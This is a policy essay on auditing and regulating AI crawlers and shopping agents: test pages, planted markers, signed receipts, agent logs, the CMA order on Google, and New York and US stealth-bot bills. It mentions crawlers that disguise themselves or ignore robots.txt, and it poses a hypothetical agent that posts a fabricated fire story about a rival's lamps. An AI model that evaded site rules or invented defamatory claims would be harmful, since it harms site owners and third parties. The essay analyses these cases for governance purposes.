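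An automated visitor is easier to audit if its operator has published exact rules for it. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues did this for their merchant-side benchmark of October 2026, which tests how well shops' websites serve agents. Their software names its operator, sends about one request per second, waits out any "Crawl-delay" of up to 120 seconds, and never opens a cart, checkout or login page. A merchant can check all of this in its own log. Yet three of the four large merchants assessed in full refused the software access to the pages describing their offers. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read all three sites, although it was harder to audit.

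### Test pages

A test page gives clearer evidence than an ordinary log because no compliant crawler should open it. The owner creates a page, disallows it in robots.txt, waits at least a day so that crawlers can reread the file, and then links to the page from a place where people are unlikely to click. A crawler that fetches the page either ignored the rule or never read it, and the owner can tell which from the log, because it also records requests for robots.txt. The San Diego researchers and Cloudflare used whole websites in a similar way.

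A single visit to a test page is weak evidence that a program ignores robots.txt. The file is public, so a curious person could have found the address there, and some security software opens links automatically. Visits by one program to 50 such pages are much stronger evidence. The hidden link to each test page also needs a plain label, because screen readers may announce it to blind visitors.

Test pages are less useful for web agents. An agent shopping for a desk lamp opens links that seem relevant to the lamp, so it will probably never open the test page, whether or not it would have obeyed the rule. A shop could instead add a tempting "Quick order" button and use agent-permissions.json to forbid agents from clicking it. But people would click the button too, so the shop would have to tell them apart from agents. Researchers avoid this problem by running the agents themselves, as in ScrapeBench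 and AgentHeal.

### What happened to the content

*terms.txt* states the limit of all these checks: "Once content leaves the origin [the site's server], HTTP cannot govern its use." To find out how the content was used afterward, an owner has to look for traces in an AI product's output or get information from the product's operator.

Planted markers, such as the invented facts that Seiden and colleagues used, work well for live answers. One matching fact isn't enough, though, because a chatbot could guess it by chance. Suppose 50 crawlers each see a different hometown for Alice, drawn from 1,000 possible towns. A chatbot that guesses at random will name one of those 50 towns 5% of the time. If each crawler also sees a different employer, drawn from 1,000, the chance that both guesses match the same crawler is 50 in a million, or 0.005%.

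A site owner can also use markers to test whether a model was trained on their pages. The owner writes 1,000 sentences of the same form about invented lamps, picks one at random, publishes it on many pages and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model appears, the owner measures how well it predicts each sentence. If the model was not trained on the published sentence, that sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

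This test is strong because the owner knows its false-positive rate in advance. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide. The model also may not retain a sentence that appeared only a few times in its training data, so a negative result is weak evidence that the operator respected the opt-out. A positive result shows that the text reached the model, possibly through somebody else's copy, but the owner must still show that the preference bound the operator.

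Most owners never planted anything and can only test ordinary text, by checking whether a model predicts an article unusually well or can continue it word for word. Cui and colleagues used the second kind of test. A model may also predict an article well because it is full of stock phrases or because other sites quoted it. To find out how often that happens, researchers need similar articles that the model can't have been trained on. Articles published after its training are the obvious choice, but they cover different events, so the test may partly measure an article's age.

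Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which 1,000 were in the training data. The test detects 20% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 200 articles correctly and 180 incorrectly, so nearly half of its flags are wrong, and it misses 800. The publisher might do better with a claim about the archive as a whole. If none of the articles had been in the training data, a 2% error rate would produce about 200 flags, and 380 is far more than chance would explain. But this claim depends entirely on the 2% error rate being accurate. If the true rate were 3.8%, the publisher would get the same 380 flags from a model trained on none of the articles.

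The operator may provide some information itself. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's 2025 template asks them to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A large newspaper might appear on such a list, but our shop almost certainly wouldn't. Even the newspaper wouldn't learn which articles the provider used or whether it copied them before or after the opt-out.

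### Records from the agent's side

An agent's operator can keep a log of every page the agent opened, every rule it read, every click it made and every question it asked the user. For many rules about buying and posting, this log is the most complete record. For example, a shop may want a person to confirm each purchase, but its server records only that an order arrived. The agent's log could show that the user saw the total price and approved it.

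However, the shop doesn't hold that log, and the operator could have left things out. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues grade evidence by what it can support. The agent's own record of a page shows only that the agent reports having seen it. A merchant's signed offer shows that the merchant committed to those terms. A copy made by an independent witness can show what the site displayed at a given time, and a payment processor's record can show the amount and date.

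In the four full assessments, the only evidence for any term the agent could determine was the agent's own record, the weakest grade of evidence. None of the four merchants (an airline, a resort, a subscription service and a hotel) signed an offer before the purchase. If the customer later disputed the refund terms, they would have only the agent's record to set against the merchant's account. The pilot was small, with one visit to each merchant and an AI assistant as the only rater. It also stopped before the checkout, where a confirmation message might have provided better evidence.

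Signed receipts would give both the site and the agent a record of each request. Under *terms.txt*, the agent signs its request and declares a purpose, such as search or AI training. The site checks the request against its terms, then sends the agent the page with a signed receipt, which records the operator, the purpose, the version of the terms, the path, the time and a fingerprint of the agent's signature. The site keeps a copy in a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so changing an old entry would disrupt every later one. In a prototype, all of this took 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request.

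A receipt shows what an operator declared, which may be false. If an operator declares "search" but never sends the site a visitor, it will look suspicious after a few months, and the receipts will show who made the declaration. Receipts don't show whether the operator trained on the pages, so contracts still have to cover that.

Similar records could help with the shop's confirmation rule. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the merchant signs the checkout it offers and a signed mandate records what the customer authorized. A shop that required a mandate for each order would have much better evidence than it has now. But a signed cart may still not match what the customer asked for, and no signature can show that the customer read the total. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for businesses and public services, recommends the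 simpler safeguard of sending the person a fresh "are you sure?" before anything important. This works even if the shop doesn't know that an agent placed the order.

Outside auditors could examine what site owners can't, including an operator's crawling code, fetch records and training data. An auditor who draws 300 opted-out pages at random and finds none of them in the training data can be about 95% confident that it contains fewer than 1% of all opted-out pages. This works only if the operator gives the auditor the whole dataset and has kept a record of each site's preferences at the time of the crawl, which the law might have to require. The tests by Search Engine World and Seiden and colleagues needed nobody's permission, but they could cover only what the products did in public.

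### Privacy and the keeper of the list

Measures that identify agents can easily be used to track people. If every user's agent had its own permanent key, every site it visited could recognize that user. Meunier and Major therefore advise against tying a key to a person and suggest tying it to a company or role instead. But if all of Buywell's customers share its key, a site that wants to stop one abusive customer may have to block millions of others.

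Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the problem that servers see the agent but not the person behind it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes one response, a hashed user ID, which is a code that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. The code protects privacy much better if each site receives a different one for the same person, because sites that received the same code could combine their records. *terms.txt* uses separate codes, so a newspaper could learn that a subscriber's agent has arrived without learning which subscriber sent it.

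Some of this tension may be unavoidable. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarizes a Cloudflare argument that a system for limiting visitors can have at most two of three properties: decentralized, anonymous and accountable. If visitors are anonymous and no central body vouches for them, a site has nobody to hold responsible. Identifying visitors can also make outside scrutiny harder. ProPublica's reporters could test Amazon's rankings because their software looked like a shopper, and a shop that can recognize every tester can show the testers something different.

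Somebody also has to decide which identities to trust. A small shop that receives a valid signature from buywell.example has probably never heard of Buywell, so it will rely on a list. Cloudflare, which more than 20% of the web uses according to *terms.txt*, keeps an influential one. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that an agent must generally act for its end users, send its requests through a platform that signs them, and comply with Cloudflare's policy to join its list of signed agents.

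Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that Cloudflare's list of agents is useful for quality control but also calls it gatekeeping. Developers have to apply and reach a minimum amount of traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. A new agent may therefore be unable to get the traffic it needs to qualify until it is already on the list. Large companies seem comfortable with Cloudflare's role. Montti (2026) reports in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that Google, Shopify and several browser makers backed PACT, Cloudflare's protocol for trust in agents, in June 2026.

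Removing an operator from the list is also one of the few ways to punish it without going to court. Cloudflare had already removed Perplexity from its verified bots by the time it published its test of the company, while Amazon's lawsuit has lasted more than a year. But Cloudflare ran the test, judged the result and imposed the penalty, and it also sells the service that blocks bots. Several competing lists would reduce Cloudflare's power, and it has published a format that other organizations could use to keep their own. Letting operators appeal to someone outside the company would also help.

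### What evidence each rule leaves

The last column below assumes an operator that would rather not be caught and provides no records.

| Kind of rule | What would show a breach | Who holds that evidence | Does it work against an unwilling operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't fetch these pages | A log entry for a disallowed page, or a visit to a test page | The site, or the company that filters its traffic | Partly: the log shows the visit, but perhaps not whose it was |
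| Wait between requests | The times of requests in the log | The site | Partly: the site must know which requests belong together |
| Agents must identify themselves | Behavior typical of software from a visitor that claims to be a person | The site or its bot detector | Sometimes, with a risk of accusing real customers |
| Agents may not post or open accounts | The agent's action log, or a signed request | The operator for the action log, the site for the request | Rarely |
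| A person must confirm each purchase | No approval in the action log, or no signed mandate | The operator or user, and the shop if it requires a mandate | Only if the shop asks the customer itself |
| Don't use this page in AI answers | A planted fact in an answer | The owner, who can question the chatbot | Often, though the page may have come through another company |
| Don't train on this page | A planted marker that the model predicts too well, or the training records | The owner for the marker, the operator for the records | Sometimes, if the owner planted markers and can test the model |
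| Keep to terms the operator accepted | A signed receipt, plus evidence of what happened later | Both sides for the receipt, usually the operator for the rest | No: the operator has to take part |

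## What regulation would have to supply

Even if our shop can prove that PhotoFinder ignored its robots.txt file, a convention gives nobody power over PhotoFinder's operator. The tasks below all require authority over people who may never have agreed to the convention. Lawmakers and regulators have attempted each task, though often for only one company or one kind of site.

| Task | A measure that attempts it | Status in early December 2026 |
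|---|---|---|
| Bind operators that decline to take part | A UK order on Google's use of publishers' content | In force, with a main deadline of December 3 |
| Fix what a signal means | California's regulations on Global Privacy Control | In force |
| Require identification | New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act | Passed in June, unsigned in mid-October, unclear since |
| Preserve records | The same New York bill, through subpoenas | The same |
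| Assign responsibility among developer, operator and user | The federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Introduced in July and sent to a House committee |
| Impose penalties | The EU's AI Act | Enforceable since August 2 |

### An order addressed to one company

A site that wants to appear in Google's search results has to admit Googlebot, and until recently Google alone decided what else to do with the pages. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued an order limiting Google's discretion over those other uses (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, CMA, 2026). The CMA had already designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to write rules for Google alone.

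Google must now let publishers withhold their content from being used to train its generative models and to ground answers in search features such as AI Overviews and other products such as Gemini. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) explains that Google may not punish publishers for doing so, for example by ranking them lower. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so our shop counts.

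Google released its AI opt-out worldwide on August 31, although the order applies only in the UK. Publishers have been slow to try it. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that publishers can opt out of all of Google's AI search features or none, and that controls for single pages are due by March 3, 2027. Publishers also didn't know how many visitors the AI features send them. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews. The order gave Google until December 3 to provide click data to UK publishers.

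The CMA expects the control to strengthen publishers when they negotiate content deals with Google. That depends on publishers being able to threaten credibly to leave, which is hard when they don't know what they would lose. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers, thinks Google wants to send them just enough traffic that they stay in voluntarily. The order also does not cover fetchers from OpenAI or Perplexity.

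### Bills that would make bots identify themselves

The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) covers crawlers, fetchers and AI agents that visit news sites. Each must send an accurate user-agent string that names the software, its version and the company behind it, and must disclose every purpose the content could serve. An operator violates the act if it runs a bot without these disclosures in a way that would burden the site or cause it economic harm. The state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation, without proving that anyone was injured.

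Only news outlets with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York qualify for protection, so our shop would gain nothing. Even those outlets couldn't sue under the bill, although the head of a New York publishers' association praises its "meaningful private right of action" in the News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation*. The bill would let publishers obtain a subpoena from a court clerk before any lawsuit, ordering an internet provider to identify the suspected operator and preserve relevant evidence.

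A subpoena to the company that carried the traffic would help a newspaper whose log shows only a network address, but it wouldn't secure an agent's action log or a developer's training records. Since January, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, but Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law specifies no penalty or enforcement procedure.

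New York's legislature passed the crawler bill on June 5. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature on October 13, and whether she has acted since is unclear. Her approval can't be assumed, since in November she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate (Clark, 2026, *Full list*).

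Three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) on July 23. A draft dated July 17 would protect any website, including our shop. It would ban unidentified bots that are likely to burden a site's technical or commercial operation. It would also ban anyone from intentionally making a bot look like a human user in connection with generative AI, even if the site isn't harmed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could also sue.

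But the draft does not let the FTC issue regulations, so no agency would specify how a bot should state its purpose. Courts would have to settle that case by case, unless operators and sites agreed on a format. A law on identification would therefore still need a convention such as Web Bot Auth, much as California's privacy law needed Global Privacy Control.

### Who answers for an agent

When the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity, it found "little to no existing caselaw" on assigning responsibility for AI agents, as EFF notes. The court decided the case on whose computer contacted Amazon. That wouldn't matter under the federal draft, which applies to anyone who would "deploy, direct, or cause to be deployed" a stealth bot. Perplexity's servers choose the assistant's clicks, which looks a lot like directing it.

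But a customer who tells an agent to buy a lamp arguably also directs it. The draft's wording increases the number of people who might be responsible without dividing the responsibility among them. New York's bill has a similar gap. NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed the bill, complained that it does not address agents acting at a customer's direction and leaves it unclear who has to comply.

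A better rule would give each duty to whoever can carry it out. Only the developer can install code that checks a site's rules or make an agent identify itself. The operator can best keep the action log, but where the agent runs on a user's computer, the developer would have to build the logging in. The user chooses the task and should answer for lying to the agent, for instance by falsely telling it that a site's owner has given permission. Amazon's terms instead put the duty to identify agents on customers who can't change what their software sends.

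### Four visitors

GPTBot, a named training crawler, requires the least regulation. It identifies itself, and in the San Diego experiment it read and obeyed robots.txt. The convention is enough to keep it off certain pages as long as OpenAI wants to comply, so a firewall rule against it would be mostly redundant. A law would matter if OpenAI changed its policy, as it did for ChatGPT-User, and could also require records of what entered the training data.

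A shopping agent that uses a customer's account is hard to govern because it looks like the customer to the shop. A machine-readable manifest helps only if the agent's developer supports it. A law requiring agents to identify themselves would add a great deal, because the shop could then treat them differently from people.

The shop's own server can enforce the rule that a person must confirm each purchase, without a law or a manifest. But an agent that can read the customer's email might click a confirmation link itself, so the shop would do better to ask for something the agent doesn't control, such as a fingerprint on the customer's phone.

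A published rule does almost nothing to stop an anonymous scraper abroad. New York's bill has no exception for foreign operators, but enforcing it would require identifying them. If the scraper rents household internet connections, a subpoena may identify only a family that knows nothing about it. Suppose the chance of identifying the operator and collecting a penalty is one in a thousand. The maximum penalty for one day, $15,000, then has an expected cost of $15. Only a technical barrier, such as a login or a limit on requests, will slow the scraper down. The law can still reach the scraper's customers. An AI company with offices in New York or Brussels is much easier to sue or fine than its anonymous supplier, so a duty not to buy pages gathered in breach of the rules might do more good than one aimed at the scraper.

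The last visitor is an agent that harms somebody who is neither its user nor the site's owner. Suppose a lamp maker asks its agent to improve the company's standing on a forum, and the agent posts an invented story that a rival's lamps catch fire. The forum may have had a rule against posts by agents, and it could have used a barrier, such as holding the post for review. Neither compensates the rival, who never had a chance to publish a rule that the agent would read.

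Defamation law covers false and damaging statements, but liability often depends on what the speaker knew or intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that concepts such as intent don't transfer easily to AI systems. The lamp maker didn't ask for a lie, the developer knew nothing about it, and a tool can't be sued. A harmful purchase, such as an order charged to a stranger's card, raises the same problem. Legislators would have to decide who pays when nobody intended the harm, and require a log of what the user asked for. A convention between sites and agents can't settle who pays, because the injured person isn't part of it.

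### Objections to legal force

EFF makes the broadest argument against strengthening these signals, in an article by Tori Noble that Techdirt republished in June. Journalists and researchers use automated tools to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, archives use them to preserve pages, and shoppers use them to compare prices. Noble objects to two IETF projects. One would let sites state AI preferences in robots.txt, which might become legally binding in some countries. The other, Web Bot Auth, would let sites admit only bots on an approved list and charge the rest. Together, she argues, they would let site operators block lawful uses they dislike.

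That veto could be broad enough to block price comparison. Anyone may walk into a shop and write down a lamp's price. But if a "Disallow" line had the force of law, a retailer could forbid price-comparison software from reading its prices for any reason, including to hide that its competitors charge less.

Kahle, who has dealt with robots.txt since it began, doubts that the files deserve such authority. He told the IETF list in July 2025 that technical staff often add an entry to fix a temporary problem and never remove it. On large platforms, the company controls the file, which may contradict the wishes of the people who wrote the pages. Lawenda's survey supports him, since vendors' defaults accounted for most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs. Kahle said he and others had fended off attempts to give robots.txt legal force in the United States. He wanted the IETF to leave AI out of the standard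 so that nobody would be tempted to try again.

Some groups oppose even a requirement that automated visitors identify themselves. *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026) presents a letter in which EFF and other groups object that the New York bill would strip automated visitors of anonymity and let media companies unmask them without showing misconduct. ZwillGen observes that the bill has no express exemption for nonprofits. NetChoice adds that it would apply even to operators who didn't know they were visiting a news site, and that it would cover security scanners, link previews and archiving services.

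A binding rule could also harm competition. A marketplace with its own shopping assistant could use the rule to keep out rival assistants, and customers would see only the offers the marketplace wanted them to see. Perplexity accused Amazon of roughly this. Small shops need protection from badly behaved agents more than Amazon does, but a law that gave every site the same power to exclude agents would most benefit the sites that customers can't avoid. The CMA's approach suggests a remedy, though its order concerns a different problem. A regulator could designate the largest marketplaces and require them to apply the same rules to rival agents as to their own.

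### What publishers reply

Publishers answer that the open web already places a burden on them. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, describes news sites as "drowning in bot traffic" that makes it harder to serve readers. News organizations backing the New York bill told the newspaper company CNHI that programs generate more than half of the traffic at some sites. The federal bill's sponsors add in *Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026) that many AI crawlers ignore existing industry standards, which would mean that the voluntary approach has already been tried and has fallen short.

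The cost to sites is a better reason for limiting bots' speed and volume than for a veto over their purpose. Noble concedes that bots can degrade sites or knock them offline, but a price-comparison tool that opens one page a minute puts little load on a server. The traffic figure comes from the bill's supporters, and total bot traffic presumably includes search crawlers that publishers welcome.

Besides limiting server costs, publishers want identification to help create a market for news content. The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* presents the federal bill as a first step toward that market, as well as a way to block bad bots. The aim is legitimate, since reporting costs money, but it is also close to what EFF fears, because a market requires sites to be able to turn away those who don't pay. Both sides largely expect identification to lead to the same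 result, but they disagree about whether it would be good.

### Three possible duties

Much of this dispute turns on how broad a legal duty would be.

| Duty on operators | Where it helps most | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Obey any published signal | Owners whose host supports only an obscure format | Typos, forgotten entries and vendors' defaults become law |
| Obey recognized signals for listed purposes | AI training | The list comes late, or favors large companies' formats |
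| Identify the bot | Agents that buy and post | Sites use the names to shut out rivals and critics |

A legal duty to obey every machine-readable convention would be unworkable. The existing formats overlap and sometimes conflict, and a shop that disallowed /checkout/ to keep crawlers out would also make it illegal for agents to buy anything there. Operators would constantly break the law by accident.

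Limiting the duty to recognized signals avoids most of these problems. The model is Global Privacy Control, which has one signal, one legal meaning and a regulator to enforce it. For AI training, a plausible candidate is the shared opt-out that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI support, provided somebody decides whether it also covers AI answers. Legislators could also exempt archives and research. A text file can't reliably provide those exemptions, because whoever writes it may not want to grant them. Buying and posting have no widely used signal to recognize, and writing agent-permissions.json into law today might lock in a format that nobody has tested on real shops.

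Identification needs much less agreement in advance, and it leaves each site to decide how to respond. The danger of requiring it depends on when the requirement applies. Neither American bill distinguishes reading a page from acting on it, but legislators could require an agent to identify itself only when it places an order, opens an account or posts something. Reporters, archives and price-comparison tools could then go on reading public pages anonymously, and shops would still know about the agents that most concern them. The agent could disclose that it is software and who makes it without naming its user. Publishers would gain little from this narrower duty because they object to agents reading their pages. They would have to rely on recognized signals and barriers.

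### Agents that follow the law by default

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025 that developers build agents to refuse illegal actions, even when a user orders those actions and would benefit from them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their argument that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, assumes those people have their own duty to obey the law. Employers therefore can't escape the law by having an assistant break it for them, but this safeguard disappears if the assistant is an AI agent with no such duty.

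Customers may not demand it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) remarks that people once predicted society would reject autonomous agents until someone could make them safe, and that this prediction has turned out wrong. Neither the New York bill nor the federal draft requires it.

A law-following agent would help most with the forum post, where it should refuse to invent a fire whatever the lamp maker wanted. It would do less for robots.txt, because it would have to obey a site's file only where the law makes the file binding, and US law mostly doesn't. It would also make mistakes. ScrapeBench's agents often misread the terms of service they opened, and it can be much harder to judge whether a post is defamatory or a contract applies. A short list of recognized signals would suit these agents better than a general instruction to obey the law, because code could check the signals.

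The proposal also makes it more important to write the law well. People routinely ignore silly or outdated rules with little harm. If millions of agents obeyed every binding "Disallow" line, a forgotten entry like the one Kahle found at the Library of Congress would shut them all out.

Some harmful behavior would remain legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points to acts that are harmless when people do them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. A shopper may check a lamp's price as often as she likes, but if a million agents check it every minute, the shop's server could collapse even though each agent may be acting lawfully. If the agents honored a request to slow down, that would help the shop more than if they only obeyed the law perfectly.
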